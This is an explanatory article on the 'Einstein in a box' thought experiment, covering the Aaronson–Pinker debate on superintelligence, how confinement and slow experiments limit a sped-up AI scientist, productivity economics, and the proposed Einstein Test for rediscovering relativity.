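# The "Einstein-in-a-box" test: would an AI that reasons like a top scientist change research and the economy?

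## What the thought experiment asks

"Einstein in a box" is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). The question is whether science would advance faster and the economy would grow faster if a machine could reason as well as a top scientist but existed only inside a computer. People who agree that such a machine is possible, or even that it already exists, can still give very different answers.

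In the thought experiment, a physicist types in a problem, such as a measurement that the accepted theory does not explain, and receives the reply Albert Einstein would have given. The system reasons as he did, with his habit of asking what an observer would notice in a falling lift or alongside a beam of light. It works in a simulated study that has a desk, paper and a library of physics, but no laboratory. If it needs to know how far starlight bends near the Sun, somebody outside has to travel to an eclipse, photograph it and type in the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson invented the simulated study, and in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) he argued that an Einstein simulated at a thousand times human speed would clearly count as superintelligent.

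### Where the wording comes from

The thought experiment has no known founding paper. The phrase appears in the reader comments on Aaronson's June 2022 post, which sets out a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker. A commenter signing as "dubious" asked how much of Einstein's work came from his surroundings, such as something he happened to see on a particular day, and doubted that a "Brilliant Einstein in a Box" could work without a simulated world to live in and learn from. Earlier in the thread, J. Storrs Hall wrote that he had always called the argument "Google in a box", since a large company already performs intellectual feats beyond any single person, even at normal speed.

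A limited search of the web, preprints and news found no earlier or more prominent use of the exact phrase, but some similar phrases are much better known. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and Fortune (2026) reported his warning that one might arrive within one or two years. The closest prominent wording comes from Thomas Wolf, who changed Amodei's geniuses to a "country of Einsteins" in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) and asked what it would take to create "an Einstein in a data center".

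The idea is older than any of these phrases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Kevin Kelly argued the opposite in *Thinkism* (2008), on the blog The Technium. "Thinkism" was his name for the belief that thought alone can solve problems. He expected machines smarter than people to come, but "not much" to happen the day after.

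### How tightly the box is closed

What the machine could achieve depends on its confinement, meaning the limits on what it may receive from the outside world and what it may do there. Writers on the subject have at least three levels of confinement in mind and do not always say which one they mean.

Under the strictest grade, the machine has no contact with the world and can only think, using a stored record of what people already know. Yudkowsky's webcam example comes close to this, because the machine receives a few frames and cannot ask for more. The case for expecting anything from a sealed box rests largely on the real Einstein. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that Einstein had almost no experimental data to go on when he devised general relativity. Einstein used the one relevant anomaly, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, mainly as a check at the end. He worked from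 the laws physicists already had and asked what form a law of gravity must take to fit with them.

The apple example also shows the limits of reasoning without new observations. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to register. Three frames therefore give no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. Yudkowsky claims only that Einstein's theory would be on the list of candidates. A machine cut off from the world can add to or reorder that list by reasoning, but when two theories fit its stored data equally well, it has no new evidence to decide between them.

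A looser grade allows conversation with human scientists. Aaronson's simulated Einstein works this way, as did the historical one, who learned the mathematics of curved spaces with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann. Colleagues bring news, raise objections and point to problems worth working on. Conversation partly answers the commenter's worry about a mind without a world, but it also makes the machine wait for partners who think at human speed. For a system running a thousand times faster than a person, a reply that takes one day arrives after almost three years of its own time.

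The loosest of the three grades also lets the AI order experiments. Aaronson lets his Einstein propose them and human physicists carry them out. *The Einstein Test* (2025), by Benrimoh and colleagues, proposes giving a machine only what scientists knew before a famous discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery. The machine may likewise request experiments and receive the results, provided that people of the period could have done the work. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes existing "self-driving" laboratories in which AI designs the experiments and robots run them, which shortens the time between experiments.

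Once the machine can order experiments, the objection in *Thinkism* is about the time they take. Kelly argues that cells grow at their own pace and that particle physicists, however clever, learn nothing new without a collider. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people overrate such delays, since a civilisation with space flight could have tested Einstein's theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. The reply is partly fair, but it assumes the satellites are already in orbit, and somebody has to build and launch them first.

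### Four claims in one picture

Whatever the grade of confinement, the thought experiment runs together four claims:

1. A machine can reason as well as a top scientist.
2. People could tell that it does.
3. Research would then speed up.
4. Economic output would follow.

Enthusiasts tend to move through these steps quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is no reason in principle why AI could not overtake the best humans at the sort of insight that set Einstein apart. In its simple model, a roughly thousandfold increase in AI research effort produces more than a century of technological progress within a decade. But each step needs its own support, and critics dispute different steps.

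Some people doubt that an AI could reason like a top scientist. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the principles of a theory, and that the scientist has to make an intuitive jump. Philosophers call this abduction, which means proposing a new hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. *The Socratic PAUSE* treats it as an open question whether AI can make this jump, now that a system called Co-Scientist has produced hypotheses and laboratories have confirmed some of their predictions.

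Others ask how anyone would know that a model reasons like a top scientist. A model that produces the theory of relativity may only be repeating its training texts. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tries to avoid this problem by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary, so that a model has to work out the solution instead of recognising it.

Even people impressed by AI systems disagree about whether better reasoning would speed up research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), reports that Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, did in hours what would take a research team weeks or months, but still concludes that AI will not speed up science yet. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will discover simple laws in artificial worlds, or rediscover old theories, without making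 comparable advances in real physics. Even a system that reasoned as well as Einstein could make few new discoveries if the remaining theories are too complicated or beyond the reach of any feasible experiment.

The claim about output needs two terms from economics. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use it as their usual measure of technical progress. In the standard textbook form,

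Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to capital, and A is total factor productivity. Nobody observes A directly. Economists work out its growth as what remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and α is one third. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points for total factor productivity. The subtraction matters for AI because data centres are capital. Giving each worker more equipment (capital deepening) raises output per worker, but RAND notes that it does not always bring lasting gains in efficiency. A boom in building data centres can therefore raise output before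 the AI running in them makes any discoveries.

The other term, transformative AI, means AI whose effect on the economy or society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) stresses that such AI need not match human ability in every area. He also reports a numerical definition from *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which is AI that makes total factor productivity grow at least three to five times as fast as in the past. If the past rate were 1% a year, productivity would have doubled about every 70 years. At three to five times that rate, it would double about every 23 to 14 years. Both definitions depend on the technology's effects, so even a perfect Einstein in a box would not count as transformative AI until it had changed the economy.

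This is why one can accept the first claim and deny the last without contradiction. The economics writer Noah Smith comes close to doing so in a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion. Smith grants that people have built machines smarter than themselves, but observes that daily life has hardly changed and that productivity growth has been decent, though not amazing. Smith is describing the situation so far, and still thinks large gains are possible. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a prediction in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Karpathy expects artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that economies have seen for two and a half centuries.

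General relativity shows how long a discovery can take to affect economic output. Einstein completed it in 1915, and its best-known practical use, correcting the clocks on navigation satellites, came some sixty years later. If a boxed Einstein had produced the theory in 1905, gravitational physics would have been ten years ahead, but it is hard to name a product that would have reached the market sooner. Other discoveries find practical uses faster, and some economists expect discovery and output to be much more closely linked in future. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes human intelligence as the economy's present bottleneck and anticipates an economy in which intelligence is abundant and easy to copy.

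Output could also jump without an AI that out-thinks Einstein. Smith is optimistic partly because it is easy to run many copies of an AI at once, and because AI can gather the small unwritten tricks that factories depend on. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have similarly debated whether a transformation would come mainly from superhuman researchers or from something more widespread.

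### Why people reach for a picture instead of a test score

Developers usually measure AI models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Benchmarks are poorly suited to recognising an AI that reasons like Einstein, though they are easy to run and compare, and work well enough for most purposes.

A benchmark is saturated when the strongest models answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores no longer separate them or measure any further ability. Harder questions postpone saturation but leave another problem in place. Wolf was an excellent student who could guess what the examiners would ask, but became an average researcher who struggled to invent anything that was not already in a book. Wolf's complaint about demanding tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath is that they resemble those school exams, because people have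 already chosen the questions and know the answers. Wolf places a system that only does well on such tests in a "country of yes-men on servers". Copernicus had to doubt what every authority of his day taught, and an exam of the time would have marked his answer wrong.

The dissatisfaction has lasted. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses how to build better measures of machine cognition.

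The boxed Einstein avoids these faults, since it has no maximum score and lets the machine choose its own questions. But it can't be used for measurement, because nobody can run it as it stands, and two people can imagine the same box and report opposite results. Einstein is also an unusual scientist. He is the standard example of someone who got very far on very little data, so confinement looks like less of a handicap than it would be for most research. Yudkowsky, who admires the feat, warns that people remember those who reasoned from scanty evidence and got there first, and that many others who tried it failed. Chemistry and biology offer few such cases. Marie Curie isolated radium by working through tonnes of ore, which she could not have done by thinking alone.

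## A simulated Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The simulated Einstein began as a reply in an argument about definitions. In June 2022 people were debating whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, was a step towards artificial general intelligence. Pinker objected that the term was meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. A basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules may be stupid under college rules, and a strategy for winning is stupid for a player who wants to lose on purpose. Pinker expected engineers to build better and better gadgets, but not an all-purpose superintelligence.

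Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence either, so he offered the sped-up Einstein as an example instead. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, the program would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If almost anyone would call that program superintelligent, the word means something even if nobody can define it.

### From one brain to a superintelligence

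The argument has four steps:

1. The mind is a computation, so a digital computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.
2. A computer could therefore simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and the simulation would say what Einstein would have said.
3. Engineers can speed a program up and make copies of it.
4. A sped-up Einstein, or a community of such minds, would be a superintelligence.

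Aaronson assumes that the mind is a computation. He thinks people who reject his conclusion must deny this assumption, and credits the physicist Roger Penrose with doing so openly. Penrose holds that tiny tubes inside neurons use physical processes that follow undiscovered laws and that no computer, not even a quantum computer, can reproduce. That would make it impossible to simulate Einstein. If Penrose is wrong, Aaronson says, a superintelligence is possible in principle and building one is a matter of engineering.

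Some readers also raised objections based on consciousness. One of them, James Cross, objected that simulated rain is not wet. Aaronson replied with a point from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, that simulated multiplication is still multiplication. This reply seems sufficient for the boxed Einstein, because a correct theory of gravity would be just as useful to physicists if the machine that produced it felt nothing.

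Simulating the brain would be extremely hard in practice. Nobody knows the detailed structure of Einstein's brain, partly because the pathologist who took it used warm formaldehyde instead of cold. Another reader, Bill Benzon, pointed out that more than a hundred chemicals carry signals between neurons, and a simulation might need the right amount of each at every junction. Aaronson agreed, said the simulation might also need the glands, the rest of the body and an environment to live in, and said it all sounded "horrendous". But he still put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks one of these ingredients is impossible to compute.

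The idea of running Einstein's mind is much older than the debate. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who took part in the emails that led to the debate, wrote a dialogue called "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" in 1981. It describes a book that records Einstein's brain as numbers, with a page for each neuron. By looking up and updating the numbers, a reader could slowly work out how Einstein would have answered a question. Hofstadter's very slow Einstein and Aaronson's very fast one both assume that a mind is something one could run. Yudkowsky's 2008 essays are closer to the later argument. One of them, "That Alien Message", imagines a civilisation that thinks far faster than the beings outside it.

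Aaronson writes that if an AI Einstein is possible, it can run a thousand times faster, but that does not follow from computability alone. A computer could in principle simulate tomorrow's weather molecule by molecule, but no machine anyone could build would finish by tomorrow. The better reason to accept the factor of 1,000 is that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. The actual speedup would depend on how many steps it takes to imitate one neuron and how quickly the chips can exchange results.

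The idea of copying such a program is easier to accept, since each copy needs only another computer. Aaronson also imagines sped-up versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen, and Pinker, all able to talk to thousands of copies of themselves and one another. He expects them to quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth, leaving people to understand and carry out their ideas, though he concedes that their ability to manipulate the physical world would still be limited.

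This argument is about what is possible, not a forecast. Aaronson doesn't expect engineers to build AI by copying brains, just as they didn't build aeroplanes by copying birds. He allows that someone could accept the whole argument and still think such a machine is thousands of years away. Pinker objected that AI wasn't heading in this direction, because Einstein pictured physical situations and worked through equations, whereas a neural network would absorb statistical patterns from billions of solved problems. That was a reasonable doubt about the technology of 2022, but it doesn't refute the argument, which needs only one possible route to such a machine. For the same reason, the argument gives no date, cost or probability.

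### What a factor of 1,000 does to time

The arithmetic is simple: time inside the box equals 1,000 times the time outside.

| Event | Time outside | Time for the simulated Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague explains a result | 10 minutes | 1 week |
| Work from special relativity (1905) to general relativity (1915) | 3.65 days | 10 years |
| A one-month experiment | 1 month | 83 years |
| Wait from the eclipse of May 1919 to the announcement of its results that November | 161 days | 441 years |
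| One year of running | 1 year | 1,000 years |

Aaronson's estimates fit these figures. Half a year's work on special relativity would take a little over four hours, and the decade that followed would pass within a week. The simulation would then have more than 980 years of thought left in the first calendar year.

A one-month experiment would last 83 years for the simulated Einstein, longer than the 76 years the real one lived. It could use that time to think about the previous result and plan a response to every possible outcome of the next. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, it could complete only twelve a year, as many as an ordinary laboratory. Aaronson accepts that the wait would be "excruciatingly long" and answers that a program never gets old. The wait need not bother the people outside, who could pause the program. For them, the speed-up is much more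 valuable when a problem needs more thought than when it needs more data.

### Is speed the right thing to increase?

Pinker's main reply is that intelligence is a set of mechanisms that do particular things, not a substance that Einstein had a lot of. He argues that people who treat it as a substance imagine adding more of it without saying what the addition would do. This is a good objection to assuming that a faster mind is a wiser one, but a weaker objection to the simulation, which would copy Einstein's mechanisms whatever they were. A reader called Andrew Gauthier also questioned Pinker's basketball example on Aaronson's blog, arguing that the two sets of rules may call for different strategies but the same player can work out both.

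Pinker added that brilliance does not carry over from one subject to another, since "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein misjudged quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States, while it alone had nuclear weapons, to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless it submitted to such a government. A faster machine would only produce such advice sooner. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, thought Pinker was changing the standard, because a machine that found relativity in a couple of hours would be impressive enough without being good at politics. Aaronson had also proposed simulating many kinds of thinker. Pinker's examples still show that a superintelligence in physics could be an unreliable adviser on everything else, which matters if people are inclined to trust it.

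His next objection is mathematical. A thousandfold speed-up would let a machine search exhaustively through theories that are only slightly more complex. A theory's complexity can be measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to write it down. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so a thousandfold speed-up covers about ten more bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. If a machine could check every 50-bit candidate in a year, the faster version could check nearly every 60-bit candidate in the same time, a gain of little more than one typed character.

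Suppose the correct theory takes 200 bits to write down, about as much as 25 typed characters. A machine that tested a billion candidates a second would need roughly 5 × 10^43 years to try them all. Running it a thousand times faster would cut that to 5 × 10^40 years, which is still far too long. Pinker concluded that scientific progress depends more on the quality of the search than on its speed, because the search has to focus on the small part of the space of possible theories where true ones are likely to be.

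Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". The machine in his argument was a sped-up simulation of Einstein, so it was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts. The real Einstein got from special to general relativity in ten years without trying every possible equation. A thousandfold speed-up would cut those ten years to days, no matter how many equations he had skipped. Aaronson could have imagined a machine with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible.

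His answer works for discoveries that Einstein made. It is less conclusive about the ones that would come next, because those may be harder. Suppose the time Einstein needs doubles whenever a theory becomes d bits more complex. The speed-up then extends his reach by

d × log₂(1,000) ≈ 10d bits.

In a blind search d is 1, and the gain is only ten bits, as in Pinker's objection. If Einstein's shortcuts raise d to 20, the gain is about 200 bits, enough to write down a second theory as long as the one in the example. Nobody has measured d for Einstein or any other scientist, and it could vary by field. The disagreement is therefore partly over the factual question of how fast problems get harder for someone who is already very good at them.

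### How long could relativity have come sooner?

Pinker's last objection is that faster thinking would not make data arrive faster. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials take time, and scientists use their results to decide which theories are worth exploring next. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", he wrote. Aaronson had already conceded most of this by making his Einstein wait for human experimenters. They still disagreed about how much thinking alone could achieve between experiments.

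Araújo estimated how much earlier a superintelligence could have discovered relativity. He argued that special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the classical theory of electricity and magnetism, which he dated to 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it then, 43 years before Einstein did. General relativity also needed Newton's theory of gravity and the geometry of curved spaces. Since mathematicians had developed that geometry without experiments, Araújo supposed that the machine could do the same and reach general relativity 53 years early.

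Both figures rely on hindsight. In 1862 James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism was new and had rivals, and Heinrich Hertz did not produce the radio waves it predicts until the late 1880s. A machine of 1862 could have worked out what followed if Maxwell was right, but it would have had less reason than Einstein had to accept the theory. A more cautious reading is that 43 and 53 years are upper limits on the delay caused by slow thinking. Saving even a fraction of that time would be a large gain. But relativity is an unusually favourable case, and how much slow experiments hold back research varies by field.

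### Would the ideas run out?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had also been part of the emails, imagined speeding up a mediocre physicist in 1910 who rejected special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Running a thousand times faster, this physicist would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. Einstein was not a thousand times more intelligent than such people, and he may not have scored higher on a measure like IQ. Davis concluded that speed has little to do with what made Einstein exceptional.

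Davis did not deny that a fast Einstein would have produced the papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity in a week, leaving aside his need to talk to other people. But he doubted that anyone could say how much more would follow. Aaronson can answer the objection about the mediocre physicist, since he never claimed that speed could turn an ordinary scientist into a great one. Davis's doubt about what would come after general relativity is harder to answer. Aaronson thinks it possible that Einstein, given a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge, would not add very much to what he achieved, but he calls that a radical position and not a reasonable default.

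Einstein's own life offers some evidence on this point. In *Einstein-Years*, an essay about the debate on the blog 4gravitons, a theoretical physicist notes that we already know what Einstein did with 76 years. His early work was astonishing, but he then spent decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress. The physicist's explanation is that Einstein's background, temperament and interests were right for one group of problems but later led him towards a theory that was not going to work. The essay does not blame his age. Given a thousand years, any genius might run out of problems that suited them.

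Einstein still produced some important work in his later decades. In 1935 he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published the paper on quantum mechanics that became the starting point for work on entanglement, the linked behaviour of separated particles. But the paper challenged an existing theory rather than proposing a new one, and he never found the unified theory on which he spent most of his effort. Physicists knew little about the forces inside the atomic nucleus at the time, so he may have lacked data as well as the right cast of mind, and we can't tell from one career how much each contributed.

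The essay then repairs Aaronson's argument. 4gravitons writes that many physicists found the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, over a century of work, but that Einstein working alone for a century would not have found it. The machine should therefore simulate a population of scientists that keeps producing new geniuses. A thousand researchers running at a thousand times human speed would do a million researcher-years of work in one calendar year. Such a machine would be much more expensive and harder to build, but that doesn't matter to an argument about what is possible.

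Simulating a community deals well with the narrowness of a single mind but does nothing about the shortage of data. The physicists who found the Standard Model had particle accelerators, whereas simulated physicists would have to ask someone to build theirs. String theory, the essay's other example of a community's discovery, is a warning because generations of able people have worked on it and no experiment has confirmed it.

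Aaronson made a similar revision when he answered Davis. He said the Einstein example might have been unfortunate if it made people think he believed in the unlimited power of a lone genius, and asked Davis to imagine a whole community of great thinkers producing novels and scientific papers at the click of a button. Davis replied that a great novel comes from a lifetime of experience. He argued that a faster Jane Austen might have finished *Pride and Prejudice* almost at once, but that another click would not necessarily have produced *Emma*. He also answered "So what?" to the idea of speeding up all of human history, since everything would just happen a thousand times faster.

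The last remark holds only if everything speeds up together. In Aaronson's example, the thinkers speed up but factories, patients and telescopes do not, so people outside would see a great deal of new thought within their lifetimes. Aaronson came to think the disagreement was almost entirely about how much pure intellect can change the world. He proposed a weaker claim he hoped both sides could accept, that civilisation was about to find out what happens when problem-solving ability increases massively and almost everything else stays the same.

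### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

The debate resumed in July 2022 with an argument from the writer Sarah Constantin. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor that accounts for much of this pattern "g", and Pinker has defended it as statistically valid. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson relays Constantin's question of why g could not extend somewhat beyond the highest level yet seen in a human.

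Pinker replied that g describes differences among people, who occupy a narrow range. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may tend to have better sound systems, so an overall score is useful to buyers, but it does not explain how an engine works or how to build a "supervehicle". If superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, he added, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

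That point about g seems right, because a correlation found among human brains need not hold among machines, which can do very well on one test and very badly on the next. Constantin's argument therefore supports the case for superintelligence less strongly than the simulated Einstein does, since the simulation does not depend on a single scale of intelligence.

There have been attempts to define such a scale for machines as well. Aaronson mentions the 2008 doctoral thesis of Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg and his supervisor Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

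Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

The formula starts from a definition very close to Pinker's own, attaining goals in environments, and adds up the results into one number, which weakens his claim that no logician had ever set out a model of general intelligence. The number is still not useful in practice, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and a different choice of weights would rank the same agents differently. Pinker could fairly say that the weights unify the measure, rather than any single mechanism inside the agent.

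Pinker then compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can describe those powers and would recognise them on sight, but that does not mean that a physiology called "superpower" exists, or that athletes could acquire it by taking more steroids. He said superintelligence is incoherent in the same sense. Aaronson thought Pinker had changed his position. By "coherent", Aaronson meant that people could recognise the thing if they saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, although physics forbids it, but a square circle is not. Aaronson argued that if Pinker now meant that superintelligence could not exist, he needed a reason in physics or biology.

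Aaronson argued that it would be surprising if the human brain had come close to the physical limit of intelligence. The birth canal, the need to move about and a tight supply of energy all limited its size, and evolution did not shape it for advanced mathematics. He suggested a standard based on understanding and insight rather than speed, namely a mind that surpasses von Neumann by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person.

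Pinker answered that people are poor judges of what they would recognise, and that a coherent, physically possible device may never be built. In the 1960s forecasters promised nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which nobody has built because they would be very hard to make and of doubtful benefit. Driving had also proved far harder to automate than he expected. Aaronson countered with the example of a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device that plays music, orders food, writes documents and does difficult sums. The sceptic would have been wrong to think that no one machine could do all these tasks, even though each was hard.

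The computer is a good example of a bundle that looked arbitrary but was not. It also had a theoretical basis, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one machine could carry out any computation, given the right instructions. Nobody has an equally practical theorem about insight. By this stage, though, the two men were arguing about difficulty, cost and demand. Aaronson had wanted to move the argument to such engineering and economic questions from the start.

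### The debate in 2026

Pinker has continued to question the idea, now mostly in a dispute about whether AI could destroy humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepted that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and four days later he was a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast. The questions listed for that episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), include what "superintelligence" means.

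Aaronson has moved much further. In May, after an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, Aaronson (2026) returned to his old premise in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. He asked what sceptics think will stop AI, and why, if it does not lack some uncomputable ingredient of the kind Penrose proposes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects a permanent limit on what AI can do. It is a weaker challenge to someone who expects AI to be slow or expensive in certain fields, or to run short of data.

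By August, Aaronson thought this was "pretty clearly" the last year of mathematical research in its familiar style (*Enough with all the world-historic milestones*). In September, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". Although he still unloaded the dishwasher, he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

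In 2022 he told Davis that the future would belong more to AI than to people once AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, design new fusion reactors from a vague description and write literary masterpieces by the thousand. On 20 November 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models had proved the hypothesis. The proof counts against Pinker's doubt about the direction of AI, at least in mathematics, because the models found it without anyone copying a mathematician's brain. It doesn't affect Pinker's point about data, since a proof needs no laboratory.

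Practical results have been slower to appear. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of them. He had no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas. He expects that understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone will take years, because human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds" and have 17.4 million lines of computer-checked proof to explain and reconstruct.

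## Testing whether a model can rediscover relativity

Nobody can run Aaronson's simulated Einstein, but researchers can give the Einstein test to a real model trained only on texts from before the discovery. No model is known to have passed the test by rediscovering relativity, but the models tried so far were small and weak, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best AI of 2026 could do under the same conditions.

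### The protocol

David Benrimoh, Nace Mikus and Ariel Rosenfeld set out the first version of *The Einstein Test* in January 2025. The computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone joined them for a shorter version in May 2026. *The Einstein Test* treats great discoveries of the past as exam questions with known answers. It includes only discoveries that took creative thought, which rules out lucky finds such as penicillin and the results of exhaustive search. Its example of exhaustive search is the periodic table, an odd choice because Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table for elements nobody had yet found.

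The test has seven steps:

1. The developers submit a description of their system and of how they train it. A committee of scientists, historians and AI experts checks that nothing in the training favours a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals which breakthrough it has chosen. The developers may not adjust the system to suit it.
3. The committee collects everything people knew before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system trains on this collection and can return to it during the test.
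4. The committee gives the system the questions that scientists of the time could not answer, worded so as not to hint at the solution.
5. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment the system asks for, if people of the period could have done it.
6. The system runs until it announces an answer or gives up.
7. Experts check the answer and compare it with the historical theory. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the original or includes it.

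The order of the first two steps stops developers from building a system that is good at relativity and little else. In the fifth step, the system can get results from an experiment that was impossible at the time only if it first invents the apparatus. The 2025 version also lets the team refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery needed. The committee would set limits on time and computing power too, though people may disagree about what is reasonable.

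The fourth step may be the hardest to get right, because historians would have to find out what questions the discoverers were asking before they made their discoveries. The 2025 version adds that the system should not get the impression that an answer exists, because giving up has to be a real option.

Both versions suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which shows how easily hindsight can enter the test. Nobody in 1904 had observed a moving clock run slow. Special relativity predicts the effect, and Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell first measured it directly in 1938. Telling a physicist in 1904 that time dilation needed explaining would have given away one of the strangest parts of the answer. A fairer question is the one that opens Einstein's 1905 paper: if moving a magnet past a coil of wire produces the same current as moving the coil past the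 magnet, why did the physics of the day explain the two cases differently?

### When two theories count as the same

The authors prefer physics and mathematics because experts can check whether two theories that look different come to the same thing. In special relativity, the core equations relate the position x and time t that one observer measures to those of another observer moving past at speed v:

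x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. A system that derived these equations would seem to have passed. The difficulty is that Hendrik Lorentz had published them in almost the same form in 1904. Lorentz kept the ether, a substance that physicists thought filled space and carried light waves, and treated t′ as a mathematical aid. Einstein dropped the ether and took t′ to be the time a moving clock really shows. The two theories make the same predictions.

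Checking whether the system's equations are formally equivalent to Einstein's therefore can't distinguish his work from Lorentz's, and texts written up to 1905 already contain most of those equations. The judges would have to decide from the system's explanation whether it had grasped the new idea of time. Physicists could reasonably do this, but the result would be a less clear yes or no than the test is meant to give.

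General relativity suits the check better, because nobody had its final equations before 1915. It also shows the weakness of a softer way of scoring that the 2025 version allows, which is to measure how close the system comes to some known quantity, such as an orbit. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity bends a ray of light passing its edge by an angle of

2GM/(c²R),

where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. This comes to about 0.87 seconds of arc. The finished theory gives exactly twice as much. A score based on this number would give the Einstein of 1911 half marks, although he had not yet arrived at the central idea that mass curves space. The authors themselves expect that measuring closeness would be difficult.

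They say it would be remarkable for an AI to reproduce even one such discovery, and extraordinary to reproduce five or ten. Testing the AI on several discoveries would also help with judging, since one generous verdict would matter less.

### Hassabis's version

The best-known version of the test is simpler. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described it at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. He proposed to "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he offered passing this test as a sign of true artificial general intelligence.

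Hassabis has also suggested an earlier cutoff. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses this version, in which the model's knowledge stops in 1901 and it has to rediscover special relativity.

A model trained only on text up to the end of 1911 could start from Einstein's half-finished work on general relativity. By then, special relativity was six years old and Hermann Minkowski had recast it as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime. Einstein had published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had used it to calculate how much gravity bends light. The model would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry and find the right equations, which took Einstein four years, several mistakes and a friend's help with the mathematics.

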